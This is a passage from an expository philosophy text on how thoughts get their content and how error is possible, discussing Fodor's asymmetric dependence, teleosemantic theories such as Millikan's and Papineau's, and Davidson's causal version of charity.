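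The third objection is more serious. If a fox had wandered into the lesson on the last day, it would presumably have caused DOG, since the same sort of fox causes DOG the following week. The training may have involved only dogs, but it left Ines with a symbol that dogs *or foxes* would set off, so by the standard of the lesson, DOG means *dog or fox*.

Dretske couldn't easily reply that only what actually happened in the lesson matters. Fodor reports Dretske's view of someone who lives on a planet with both H₂O and XYZ, the liquid from Putnam's Twin Earth, and learns the word "water" from samples of only one. According to Dretske, her concept covers both liquids, because the other one would have produced the same response.

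One obvious difference between the dog and the fox is that the teacher would have corrected Ines about the fox. But if this determines what DOG means, then DOG means *dog* because the teacher intended it to. An intention already has a content, so we would have to explain the contents of the teacher's thoughts. We would also have given up Dretske's main idea, that correlations between symbols and the world determine meaning.

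The training doesn't rule out the other kinds of cause either. An electrode would have produced a DOG token during the lesson, and a question about Fido might have too. The teacher couldn't exclude retinal images, because Ines needed them to see each dog.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his own solution in 1987 and revised it in 1990. It starts from the thought that foxes cause DOG only because dogs do. We can adapt the Stanford Encyclopedia's statement of the theory to Ines's symbol. DOG means *dog* if:

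1. It is a law that dogs cause DOG.
2. If anything other than a dog causes DOG, its power to do so depends on the fact that dogs cause DOG, and the fact that dogs cause DOG does not depend on it in return.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link between dogs and DOG would immediately break the other links.

The "law" in the first condition needn't be like a law of physics. In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam compares it to a geologist's generalisation that, other things being equal, one layer of rock lies below another.

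For the fox, the second condition comes down to two counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if things were different:

- (a) If dogs did not cause DOG, foxes would not cause it either.
- (b) If foxes did not cause DOG, dogs would not cause it either.

The dependence is asymmetric if (a) is true and (b) is false. Ines thought DOG when she saw the fox because it looked like a dog. If the sight of a dog didn't make her think DOG, the sight of something that looked like a dog presumably wouldn't either, so (a) seems true. But she could learn to recognise a fox by its narrow muzzle and thick tail. Foxes would then stop causing DOG and dogs would go on causing it, so (b) seems false.

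If DOG meant *dog or fox*, neither link would depend on the other. That gives Fodor a reason to reject the disjunction without finding a special situation in which Ines makes no mistakes. He can also explain prompts, because the question about Fido makes Ines think DOG only because dogs set off DOG, whereas dogs would still set it off if nobody ever asked about Fido. Fodor emphasised this advantage. In ordinary life, all sorts of things cause thoughts about cows, and those thoughts are still about cows.

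The third condition excludes cases in which one link depends on another only historically. In Pavlov's experiments, a bell came to make dogs salivate because food already did. But once a dog has learned the association, the bell would still make it salivate if food suddenly stopped doing so.

Foxes could cause DOG without dogs causing it, for example if the symbol meant *fox*. According to Boghossian, Fodor's counterfactual (a) therefore requires only that a situation in which dogs alone cause DOG be closer to the actual one than any in which something else causes DOG and dogs don't.

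The table shows how the three proposals deal with the unwanted causes.

| Cause of a DOG token | Stampe's normal conditions | Dretske's learning period | Fodor's asymmetric dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fox in bad light | Excluded, if we can say what is normal | Not excluded, because a fox would have caused DOG during training | Excluded, if Ines could learn to tell foxes from dogs |
| An electrode | Excluded, if we can say what is normal | Not excluded, because an electrode would have caused DOG during training | Not excluded, because it works whether or not dogs cause DOG |
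| A question about Fido | Not excluded | Not excluded, if it would have caused DOG during training | Excluded |
| A retinal image | Not excluded | Not excluded, because images were present throughout training | Disputed |

### Is the dependence really asymmetric?

Cummins objects to the two counterfactuals. Dogs and foxes both cause DOG in two steps. The animal causes a doggy look (it looks like a dog to Ines), and the doggy look causes DOG. We can imagine either step failing.

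To make (a) true, we have to break the second step, so that doggy looks no longer cause DOG and neither dogs nor foxes do. To make (b) false, we have to break the first step for foxes, so that they no longer look like dogs to Ines. If we instead break the first step for dogs, perhaps by giving them all a disfiguring disease, foxes will still cause DOG and (a) will be false. If we stop foxes from causing DOG by breaking the second step, dogs will stop causing it too, and (b) will be true. So the asymmetry appears only when we stop dogs from causing DOG by breaking the second step, but stop foxes by breaking the first.

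Cummins admits he has no conclusive argument against accepting two different rules, but he thinks such a contrived condition wouldn't explain why DOG means *dog*. A defender of Fodor can reply that the rules aren't arbitrary, because we always consider the smallest change that would break a link. Ines learning about foxes' tails would be a much smaller change than every dog in the world looking different. This seems right about foxes, but it makes the theory depend on which changes count as small.

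In Putnam's example, the smallest change seems not to be the one Fodor needs. People who pretend to be soldiers cause tokens of the word "soldier". They would stop doing so if everyone became infallible at detecting impostors, but that would be an enormous change. More likely, the word would have come to mean something else, and then soldiers wouldn't cause it either. The word's links to soldiers and to impostors therefore depend on each other. The example is harder for Fodor than the fox because impostors deliberately copy whatever we use to recognise soldiers.

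The theory also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, people called both jade. Anything that stopped one mineral from causing a person's symbol would have stopped the other. Neither causal link depended asymmetrically on the other, so under the theory's conditions the symbol can't mean jadeite or nephrite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it can't mean jade under those conditions either.

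### The charge of circularity

A more general worry is that Fodor needs facts about meaning to explain the dependence. DOG is a physical event, the firing of some neurons, and something has to explain why foxes can make those neurons fire only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the firing means *dog* and that Ines takes foxes for dogs. But that is circular, because Fodor wanted the dependence to explain the meaning.

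Fodor could answer as he did about protons. If the dependence exists and we can describe it without semantic words, what maintains it doesn't matter for his purposes. This avoids a circular definition but leaves the critic's question about the neurons unanswered.

Boghossian argues that the notion of closeness is circular too. For Fodor's theory to imply that "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, a situation in which only H₂O causes "water" must be closer to ours than one in which only XYZ does. Fodor thought it would be, because the second situation requires an extra change. In both, we would have to make the two liquids distinguishable, by changing them or ourselves. In the second, we would also have to change people's intention to use "water" for the same kind of stuff as their local samples. Fodor added that we can count this change without mentioning that it is a change of intention.

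Boghossian replies that the other changes may not be equal. Suppose that a tiny alteration to the tissue in our nostrils would let us smell XYZ anywhere, but that no simple alteration would let us recognise H₂O with certainty. Then we could reach the XYZ-only situation by changing some tissue and one intention, but we might have to rebuild our senses to reach the H₂O-only situation. In purely physical terms, the XYZ-only situation may be closer, which is the wrong result. We could get the right result by giving extra weight to changes of intention, but a theory that is supposed to explain intentions can't rely on them in this way.

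I think this objection succeeds. Fodor needs a measure of distance that is defined without reference to what people mean but always gives results that match it, and he has no reason to expect a physical measure to give such results.

### Retinas and electrodes

Dogs cause DOG only through stimulation, such as light on the retina or sound in the ear, and the same stimulation would cause DOG even if no dog had produced it. So the power of dogs to cause DOG seems to depend on the power of the stimulation to cause it, and not the other way round. By Fodor's test, DOG would therefore mean some pattern of stimulation.

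Fodor replied that no particular pattern, or list of patterns, has the required role. With enough background knowledge, Ines can recognise a dog from a bark, a paw print or a chewed slipper. Somebody could learn from almost any stimulation that a dog is near, so the list would be endless, and Fodor denied that a simple symbol can mean an endless list of alternatives. This is rather like Lewis's idea that some classes are less eligible to be meant than others, although Fodor applies it to mental symbols.

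The reply creates a problem, which Boghossian illustrates with magpies. Suppose Ines is in Australia and sees a currawong, a black-and-white bird that resembles a magpie. She might think it is a magpie because she believes there are no currawongs in Australia, or because she believes whatever the Pope says and he has told her it's a magpie. If almost any stimulation can lead to a thought about magpies, given suitable beliefs, then so can almost any bird. To describe a situation in which only magpies cause MAGPIE, we would have to rule out endlessly many combinations of beliefs without mentioning what any of those beliefs is about.

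Fodor denied that such a situation had to be possible under the laws of nature. Boghossian granted this but argued that the theory still had to describe the situation without presupposing meanings. Fodor hoped to fix the meaning of each symbol separately, but what causes a symbol to occur depends on the person's other beliefs. Davidson's interpreter likewise had to work out meanings and beliefs together.

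Electrodes pose a simpler problem. If DOG is the firing of some neurons, a well-placed electrode could make them fire even if dogs had never affected Ines, so the second condition fails. As Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994, electrodes could presumably produce almost any brain event. Fodor's conditions would then seldom or never apply to actual people.

A defender of the theory can point out that Fodor offered only a sufficient condition for meaning, so a symbol that fails to meet it isn't a counterexample, just as a person who became rich without winning the lottery doesn't show that lottery winners aren't rich. But *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that we have to ask whether the condition holds for actual thinkers, not only in imaginary cases. That seems fair, since a condition that nobody's thoughts meet doesn't explain why anyone's thoughts are about dogs.

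We could instead count only causes that act through the senses. This would exclude electrodes, tumours and LSD, and we could probably state the restriction in purely physical terms. The restriction would be less plausible for thoughts that have little to do with perception, such as thoughts about prime numbers, and the problem of the retinal image would remain.

### How charity and causation fail on error

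The crude causal theory assumes that a symbol means whatever it correlates with best. Fodor called this assumption a "sort of 'principle of charity' built into causal theories of representation". A crude causal theorist chooses the property that makes most of Ines's tokens true, just as Wilson chose the man who made most of Charles's sentences true.

However, Wilson's rule does allow Charles to make a mistake. The best candidate, Julius Caesar, makes only four of Charles's five sentences true, because no single man both conquered Gaul and married Boudica. All five would be true if "Caesar" could stand for Julius Caesar in sentences about Gaul and for Boudica's husband in the sentence about the marriage. A crude causal theorist allows this kind of combination. Whatever things have caused DOG tokens, they all share the property of being one of those things, so if DOG means that property, every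 token is true. Truth-maximising charity makes error too rare, because it counts a person as wrong only when no available interpretation makes her right. Under the crude causal theory, an interpretation that makes her right is always available, so error is impossible.

Putnam's reinterpretations can make almost any consistent theory true, so truth-maximising charity comes close to ruling out error too. In both cases there are too many candidates for what a person might mean, and the only test for choosing among them is whether they make the person right.

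Lewis reduced the number of possible meanings by preferring natural classes, and a causal theorist could do the same, since naturalness doesn't depend on what anyone means. Naturalness would be a reason to prefer *dog* to *dog or paper dog*. But it wouldn't exclude *canid*, because dogs and foxes both belong to the family Canidae, which is a natural class too. If DOG meant *canid*, Ines would have been right about the animal by the bins. To exclude this meaning, we need to know more about how she uses the symbol, such as whether she would withdraw it after a closer look.

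### A charitable standard in disguise?

Each theorist's choice of good causes is suspicious because it favors the cases in which Ines is right. Stampe excludes dusk and Dretske excludes everything after the training, and both keep the occasions on which Ines uses DOG for dogs. If we had started by assuming that DOG meant *fox*, we might have said that the best conditions for using it were dusk and a view of the bins.

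This doesn't yet show that they have used charity to explain meaning. A theorist may pick out the good occasions by asking when Ines is right, and then find something else that those occasions have in common. She would have used charity to discover the theory, but it wouldn't be part of the theory. To keep charity out of the theory, she must be able to describe the good occasions without saying that Ines is right on them. Dretske can't do this if he relies on the teacher's corrections, because the teacher has to know what counts as right. Stampe can't do it unless he has an independent account of what is normal.

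Fodor doesn't mention being right in his conditions, but Putnam thinks the counterfactuals in them depend on a standard of reasonableness. When we ask what would have happened if someone had put sugar in their coffee, we ignore freak possibilities in which the sugar doesn't dissolve, although the laws of physics allow them. Putnam thinks we decide what to ignore by imagining ourselves in the speaker's place, with the same intentions but more knowledge of science, and asking which possibilities it would be reasonable to count. This is close to Grandy's principle of humanity. Fodor defended his use of counterfactuals by saying that geologists and biologists use them too. Putnam agrees that they may, but concludes that even their claims reflect human interests.

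If Putnam is right, Fodor hasn't reduced meaning to mind-independent facts, but he hasn't necessarily relied on charity. We use judgement to decide why a cliff collapsed, and that judgement involves no charity. To show that Fodor relied on charity, we would have to show that a preference for interpreting Ines as right or reasonable decides which possibilities count as close.

There is some reason to think it does in Ines's case. We treat the situation in which she learns to distinguish foxes from dogs as revealing what DOG means, but not the one in which she keeps responding to foxes and stops responding to dogs. This resembles Jackman's test of which commitments a speaker would keep. For Jackman, though, the test is part of charity. Fodor needs the answer to be a plain fact about which causal links would survive, and he can't show that it is without a physical measure of closeness.

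## Biological function as a standard of error, from 1984

Bodily organs seem to have the kind of natural purpose that Fodor thought might help to explain error. A heart is for pumping blood even though nobody designed it, and a heart too damaged to pump is still for pumping blood. In 1984, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a theory that such biological functions give thoughts their contents. Philosophers call such theories teleological, or teleosemantic.

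The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that most of these theories define functions historically. An organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to preserve the type. Making a thumping noise is not a function of hearts, since hearts didn't spread because of the noise. Many theorists count only fairly recent selection, because otherwise flying would be a function of penguins' flippers, which evolved from limbs once used for flight.

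A function defined this way gives us a standard of failure that doesn't involve reasons. If damage stops a gland from secreting a hormone, a biologist can say that the gland isn't doing what it is supposed to do, meaning only that it fails to do what earlier glands did. If brain states have the same sort of history, a false belief might be the same sort of failure.

### What a mental state is for

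In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense of "indicate", a state can't indicate a dog when there is no dog, but it can still have the function of indicating dogs and fail to perform that function.

Dretske illustrated a difficulty with this using marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north and therefore down into mud that contains little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The bar magnet has produced an error if the function of the bacteria's magnets is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but they are working perfectly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. They evolved because they indicated where there was no oxygen by indicating the magnetic field, so their history seems to support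 both descriptions.

The retinal image caused the same trouble for earlier causal theories. Dretske answered that a state has a definite distant object only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that object, because the state then has no fixed list of nearer causes to indicate instead. This answer implies that inborn perceptions have no definite content, and he seems to have later dropped it as a general requirement.

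Millikan considers what *uses* a representation as well as what produces it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was nearby and wasted energy when it wasn't. For Millikan, the splash therefore means danger here and now. In general, a signal's content is the condition that had to hold for its users to do their job in the way that explains why such users still exist. The producer and the user can also be parts of one animal, such as its eyes and the system that controls its muscles.

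*Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) gives a general formula for what a state represents. Suppose a state R leads to behaviour B, and the function of the system that uses R is to achieve a result E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures B brings about E. When a thirsty monkey walks to a stream, B is the walk, E is getting water, and C is that there is water in the stream. If the stream is dry but the monkey finds a pool on the way, it gets water by luck, and its belief is still false.

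"Ensures" is a strong requirement, because the monkey also relies on beliefs about where the stream is, and on facts about gravity and oxygen that it has no beliefs about. Papineau's earlier work dealt with the other beliefs by comparing the different sets in which a belief occurs, but the background facts are harder to keep out of the belief's content.

### The frog and the pellet

Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them, usually flies. Suppose a frog snaps at a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the state in its visual system represents. We can add two more tests, a dark scrap of meat on a thread and the experimenter's hand.

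| What the state represents | Snap at a pellet | Snap at a scrap of meat | Snap at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Frog food | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| A fly | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Small, dark, moving food | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |

Millikan first said that the frog's state represented an edible bug, but by 1991 she had decided that it represented frog food. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors because it fed them, and it made no difference that the food was an insect.

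Papineau prefers "flying insect". Fodor objects that we could equally well describe the frog's visual system as designed to detect small dark things, and Papineau replies that no frog ever benefited from catching a speck of dirt. But a frog doesn't benefit from an insect it fails to digest either, so perhaps the state represents something digestible, or even something that will help the frog to reproduce. To rule these out, Papineau appeals to each part's specific job. If the heart pumps properly but the blood carries no oxygen, the fault may lie with the lungs. Similarly, the prey-catching system has done its job once the frog has caught the insect, whatever happens in the stomach.

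This explains why the content doesn't extend to later stages such as digestion. It is less clear why the content is *insect* and not *food*, because the frog catches its food and catches an insect at the same moment.

Karen Neander held that the frog's visual system represents a small, dark, moving thing. The system responds to size, shade and movement but not to nutritional value, and natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The value of flies as food explains why frogs benefited from responding to small dark things, but on Neander's view it isn't part of what they see. The frog was therefore right about the pellet, though a frog with a damaged brain may snap at a hand, or at its own leg, and be wrong.

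Neander and Papineau disagree about what counts as error. Neander holds that a frog is wrong only when something goes wrong in its visual system. Papineau thinks this is mistaken, and that a healthy frog can also be wrong simply because its surroundings are unhelpful.

Others combine the two approaches. Nicholas Agar proposed that the content is small, dark, moving food. In the forthcoming paper *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, Withrington requires the content to be something that the user needs and that normally causes the state. Of the conditions that pass both tests, he chooses the one that matters most to why the system evolved. Being nutritious fails the second test, but he argues that being a fly passes because a living fly's own movements produce the moving speck that the frog responds to. On his view, the frog is therefore mistaken about both the pellet and the meat.

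Neander thought biology supported her view, and so did Peter Schulte in *How Frogs See the World* (2012), which proposed an empirical test to replace philosophers' intuitions. Scientists who study vision usually hold that animals detect the surface features of things before any deeper ones. Withrington replies that the researchers Neander and Schulte rely on describe frogs and toads as using small moving stimuli to recognise *prey*. That is a fair report of how the researchers write, but it is weak evidence that the content is *fly*, because "prey" could just be a convenient label for whatever these animals try to eat.

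Even Millikan may not have a settled view of what the frog represents. Withrington reports that in 2023 she tentatively suggested it represents only an opportunity to catch and swallow something. Bergman (2021) would accept that the frog's state has no unique content, much as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. He thinks there are good reasons to expect human beliefs to be more definite.

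Papineau suggests one such reason in another context. If a state guides many kinds of behaviour with different aims, its content has to be something that helps with all of them. The frog's state does little except make it snap, but Ines uses DOG when she buys a lead, throws a stick and rings the vet, and a fox would not serve most of these aims.

### Swampman

The best-known objection to any historical theory of content comes from Davidson, who raised it in 1987 as a possible problem for his own views. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and the molecules there forming, by coincidence, an exact copy of him. This copy, Swampman, goes home to Davidson's family and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors, so none of his parts has a historical function. If content depends on such functions, he doesn't believe that the front door is open, so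 he can't be mistaken about it even if he walks into it when it is closed.

Many people find this incredible. It's also awkward for anyone who thinks Swampman's experiences would be just like Davidson's, because if a tomato looks red to Swampman, he already seems to be in a state with content.

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no thoughts, even though it seems natural to say he does. People once found it natural to call whales fish, and biologists were right to overrule them. Being able to imagine Swampman with beliefs doesn't show that he could have them, since people in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, which is impossible.

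Papineau now answers instead that the theory describes what representation consists of in the actual world, where there are no swampmen, so an imaginary one is irrelevant. He concedes that if a real one turned up, the theory would be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte objects that even a *possible* swampman with beliefs is incompatible with reducing content to history. This seems right, because if a creature could have beliefs without the history, the history explains how we came to have beliefs, but it isn't what having them consists in.

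Papineau compares the case with watches. We could define a watch without mentioning that somebody designed it to tell the time, but we would gain nothing, because all actual watches have designers and we need to consider their intentions to understand how watches work. That is a good reason to study a mind's history, but it doesn't show that Swampman lacks a mind.

Another option is to define functions without history. On Bence Nanay's account, roughly, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the animal's fitness. Swampman's eyes would then have functions as soon as he appeared. But stated this simply, the account gives traits too many functions. A frog would benefit if its eyes could detect infected flies, but we wouldn't say that every frog's eyes malfunction because they can't.

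An interpreter who considered only Swampman's present behaviour would find him as easy to understand as Davidson. But Davidson denied that Swampman had thoughts, because by then his own theory of content also depended on the past.

### Thoughts too new for evolution

Historical theories also have to explain how ordinary people can think about recent inventions. No gene spread because it helped anyone think about iPhones. Millikan answers that a mechanism can pass on a function to something new that it produces. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the chameleon is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a branch in a shade no chameleon has encountered before, its new colour has the function of matching that branch.

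The same goes for honeybees, whose dances show other bees the direction and distance of nectar. A particular dance may be the first to indicate that exact spot, but it belongs to a system that has long guided bees successfully. Papineau applies this to the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which he doubts anyone had before him. The thought gets its content from its concepts and the way they are combined. This leaves open how the concept of a toothpick got its own content.

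Papineau and Dretske both appeal to learning. A person tries out various responses, and the ones that bring rewards tend to persist, much as useful traits do in evolution. Suppose Ines kept using DOG as a child partly because the animals that triggered it fetched the sticks she threw. This improves on Dretske's original learning period, in which a stray fox would have triggered the symbol just as a dog did. Meaning now depends on which uses were rewarded, and throwing a stick for a fox would have brought no reward. However, any animal that fetched sticks would have brought the same reward as a dog, so perhaps DOG means *animal that fetches*. This is the same problem as choosing between flies and food.

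Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) broadens the range of histories that count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a representational system on his view usually has three features:

- It produces some outcome in response to different inputs and in different conditions.
- Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome.
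- Its inner parts carry information about the surroundings, or have a structure that corresponds to them, in a way that the system can exploit.

A representation's correctness conditions then come from the explanation of how the outcome became stable, as Shea says in a reply to critics listed on PhilArchive. On this view, an ability can acquire a function within one person's lifetime. It also seems to follow that Swampman would start with no thoughts but could acquire them after his behaviour had kept him alive for a while. (Philosophers have since asked whether training gives language models functions in a similar way.)

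Some critics think Shea's conditions are too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers in response to either cold or darkness minimally satisfies the first one. None of these accounts easily covers thoughts that have never brought anyone a reward, such as a wish that yesterday had been sunny. A teleologist can say that we build such thoughts from concepts that have proved useful elsewhere, but this reply needs much more detail.

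### When an animal is usually wrong

Charitable interpreters and teleologists both assign contents according to what would count as success. Success means being right or reasonable for a charitable interpreter, and doing what helped in the past for a teleologist. The two standards can give different results for an animal that raises many false alarms.

Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and when they hear the eagle call they look up. Papineau supposes, without claiming it's true, that they give the eagle call on the slightest pretext. Say that only 5 calls in 100 are due to eagles, and the rest to clouds and aeroplanes. If a monkey loses 1 unit through the effort of looking up and 1,000 by ignoring an eagle, then over 100 calls it loses 100 by always looking up and 5,000 by never doing so. The alarm is well worth having, even though 95 of the 100 calls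 are wrong.

Papineau holds that the call means there is an eagle, because looking up is useful only when there is one. Something can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, for example, though nearly all die without doing so.

An interpreter who maximises truth would instead choose a meaning such as "something is moving overhead", which makes all 100 calls true. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, the call could mean that there *may* be an eagle, because in the monkeys' place we would also look up if we thought there was a 5 per cent chance of one. The expected loss from not looking would be 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. On this reading, all 100 calls would be reasonable warnings, and none would be false.

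It is hard to say which of them is right about the monkeys. We could ask a person who kept shouting "Eagle!" how sure he was, but a monkey that only ever looks up gives us little reason to choose between "eagle" and "possible eagle". Withrington mentions that young vervets really do give eagle alarms for many harmless birds and improve with age. This looks like learning from mistakes, but a charitable interpreter could say they are getting better at judging the risk.

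A historical standard of error can also count too many responses as mistakes. Withrington points out that running from a leopard helps only if the leopard is motivated to hunt. If benefit alone fixed content, the leopard call would mean something like "hungry leopard", and a monkey that gave the call on seeing a well-fed leopard would be wrong. Millikan can reply that the callers aren't sensitive to hunger. Withrington thinks this reply works only if sensitivity requires a causal link to the response, not just a correlation, so he adds his causal condition.

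Some teleologists also make use of reason. In a story by Paul Pietroski, creatures called kimu like the sight of red, so they climb a hill at dawn and thereby avoid predators that they have never learned to recognise. Millikan's theory implies that what they represent is the absence of predators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Price defends this result on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. She is choosing contents by how well they make sense of behaviour, as Davidson did. If this is only her evidence for what the states represent, she can still say that history is what *makes* them represent it. (Williams later divided the work, using functions for perception and action and charity for the rest.)

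The two standards differ most clearly when an animal is wrong all its life. Imagine a frog that hatches in a tank where the only things that ever fly past are pellets. For Millikan and Papineau, every snap it makes is a mistake, because its ancestors ate flies. An interpreter who maximises truth will say that the frog is an excellent detector of small moving things. Lewis's allowances for Karl's life history won't help her find an error, because this frog has never encountered a fly. She could find an error only by looking beyond this frog to frogs in general, as Lewis would on Elliott's reading.

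## Davidson puts causes into charity, 1983–2003

An interpreter who calls the frog in the tank a good detector of small moving things has inferred what it detects from what makes it snap. Davidson made a similar inference part of charity in 1983, in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge". He reprints the essay in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) and says there is no paper he would more like to rewrite.

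### The object of a belief is its cause

The essay begins with a question about knowledge. Suppose Kurt sees a green light flashing and believes that one is flashing. Davidson argues that Kurt's visual sensation causes this belief but doesn't justify it. If Kurt also notices the sensation, that may give him a reason, but then he has formed a second belief, about his sensation. Davidson therefore holds that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. This raises an old sceptical worry that Kurt's beliefs might all support one another and still be false, like the sentences of a well-plotted novel. More evidence wouldn't help, since Kurt could use it only by adding to his beliefs.

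Davidson's answer depends on how beliefs get their contents. In 1973, his interpreter assumed that Kurt was usually right, and so treated rain near Kurt as evidence of what "Es regnet" means. In 1983, Davidson argued that the rain also helps to make the sentence, and the belief Kurt expresses with it, about rain, because it regularly causes Kurt to hold the sentence true. Once we understand somebody, we can often find out what he believes before asking what caused the belief. According to Davidson, this hides the fact that we couldn't have identified his simplest beliefs without knowing their causes. In the "plainest and methodologically most basic cases", he says, we must take the objects of a belief to be its causes.

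The basic cases are sentences that people accept or reject as their surroundings change, such as "It's raining" or "There's a rabbit". The rule applies to Kurt's opinions about the Thirty Years' War only indirectly, through their links with sentences like these.

Quine had tied the meanings of such sentences to patterns of sensory stimulation. Davidson objects that the stimulation could be the same even if the outside world were completely different, so if meaning depends on stimulation, most of what we hold true could be false. To rule this out, he ties meaning to the object that causes the stimulation, in this case the rabbit.

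The new rule easily handles Grandy's party example. Paul has his belief because he sees the man in front of him, and the philosopher in the garden has nothing to do with it. The interpreter therefore takes the belief to be about the man in front of him, even though this makes it false. Davidson's rule matches whole sentences with the circumstances that prompt them and doesn't specify how to get from there to a belief about one particular man, but the extension is natural.

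Petra's case is harder, because her beliefs about Gödel came from a teacher and Schmidt's proof is among their more distant causes. In a footnote, Davidson says that his theory has little in common with Kripke's and Putnam's. On their accounts, a word can refer to something through causal links that the speaker knows nothing about, which makes systematic error more likely. Davidson's rule makes it less likely, because it takes a belief to be about whatever causes it.

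The rule must still allow some error. If a rabbit runs past at dusk and Kurt takes it for a cat, a rabbit has caused a belief about a cat. Davidson says an interpreter can't deal with error one sentence at a time. She should make Kurt as intelligible as she can, given what he does, what he says and where he is. She gives the simplest cases special weight and accepts error where she can best explain it. Kurt's "cat" at dusk counts as a mistake because she can see how he came to make it.

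Davidson avoids the trouble that the crude causal theory had with foxes by letting charity decide which causes count. Fodor couldn't have used this solution, because he wanted to explain content without relying on anyone's judgement of what makes sense. Davidson says explicitly that he isn't trying to reduce psychology to something more basic.

### The omniscient interpreter

An interpreter who follows this method will find Kurt largely right, but only by her own standards. The two of them might understand each other perfectly and share the same mistakes. Davidson admits that this often happens. His argument that it can't happen across the board has five steps:

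1. Anyone who interprets Kurt by this method will find that he largely agrees with her.
2. There could be an interpreter who knew everything about the world and everything that does or would cause Kurt to accept any sentence.
3. If she used the same method, she would find that Kurt largely agreed with her.
4. All her beliefs are true.
5. So Kurt's beliefs are largely true.

Davidson knew that "largely" is loose, because beliefs can't usefully be counted. He thought it somewhat better to say that a belief should be presumed true if it fits with a significant mass of other beliefs.

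The usual objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow. The second step is only that an omniscient interpreter *could* exist, so at most it follows that Kurt's beliefs would be largely true if she existed and could interpret him. Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton raised this objection in "Davidson's Theism?" (1985) because the argument seems to require an omniscient being who actually exists.

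A defender can try to repair the argument by imagining a world exactly like ours except that an omniscient interpreter watches Kurt without disturbing anything. Kurt's surroundings and history are the same there, so presumably he has the same beliefs, and nearly all of them have the same truth values. So if his beliefs are largely true in that world, they are largely true in ours.

The repair depends on its first step, which is doubtful. If Kurt's family had lied to him since birth, an omniscient interpreter would know it. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, she would ask what she would have believed in Kurt's place, and the answer might include many falsehoods. She has to find Kurt largely right only if interpretation requires her to agree with him, rather than just to understand why he believes what he does.

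The argument is also hard to reconcile with the causal rule. *Causation, Interpretation and Omniscience* contends that the argument's assumptions are incompatible with Davidson's view that the object of a belief is its cause, and that he should give up that view if he wants to remain an interpretationist. At the very least, the causal rule seems to make the omniscient interpreter unnecessary, because if Kurt's simplest beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them, they will usually be true even if nobody interprets him.

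Davidson later described his aim more modestly in "Afterthoughts", which he wrote in 1987. He says he had sketched an account of how communication works and had not set out to refute the sceptic. In his view, anyone who accepts the account can tell the sceptic "to get lost".

### A round red thing

McGinn replied in 1986 with a thought experiment about a brain in a vat. Suppose that a brain has spent its whole life in a vat, where a computer feeds it signals through electrodes. One pattern of signals gives it an experience just like ours when we look at a tomato. Whenever this happens, the brain says, "There is a round red thing before me." No tomato has ever affected it. Activity in the electrodes regularly causes the remark, so by Davidson's rule the remark is about the electrodes, and it is true.

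McGinn thinks this is absurd, because the brain surely has the false belief that there is a round red thing in front of it. He turns the example into a general argument against Davidson. If interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's way, traditional sceptical worries about the external world would not arise. They do arise, so he concludes that interpretation doesn't have to be charitable in that way.

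In McGinn's own method, the interpreter works out what a subject experiences before ascribing any beliefs or meanings, and then assumes that the subject trusts those experiences. In a passage quoted in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, McGinn says that a subject is interpretable only if he "by and large believes what he perceives". The brain in the vat meets this condition but is wrong about nearly everything around it. The method is still a kind of charity, since trusting one's senses is normally reasonable, but it no longer guarantees that the subject's beliefs are mostly true.

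It is hard to say what makes the brain's experience an experience of something round and red. Only electrodes have ever caused such experiences in this brain, so their content can't be explained by saying that round red things normally cause them there. McGinn could say that round red things cause similar experiences in other people, much as Lewis looked to other creatures of Karl's kind. Or he could say that the experience represents something round and red just because of what it is like to have it. That may be true, but it leaves the content of experience unexplained. An observer might therefore use McGinn's method to find out what the brain believes without being able to explain what gives the brain's states their contents.

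Davidson's verdict also has support from outside interpretationism. In 1981, Putnam used a causal constraint on reference to argue that a brain that had always been in a vat couldn't even think that it was in one, because it had never had the right contact with vats. If Oscar can't think about XYZ without some connection to it, we have a similar reason to deny that the brain can think about tomatoes. McGinn's example is therefore a problem for many causal theories as well as for charity.

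The verdict also covers fewer cases than it seems to. If surgeons put Kurt's brain in a vat last night, his words had got their meanings from rain and rabbits long before that. When he says this morning that it is raining, he is talking about rain, and he is wrong. This fits Davidson's view that Swampman has no thoughts because he lacks the right past. But the sceptic can use this, since I can't easily rule out that surgeons operated on me last night.

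McGinn's reductio is weaker than his example. That people worry about the external world doesn't show that they are right to, because a worry can seem intelligible and still rest on a mistake. If a brain has always been in a vat, it isn't obvious that its phrase "round red thing" should mean what ours does. The brain uses the phrase to keep track of a pattern that matters in its life, and it may predict very well what other patterns will follow.

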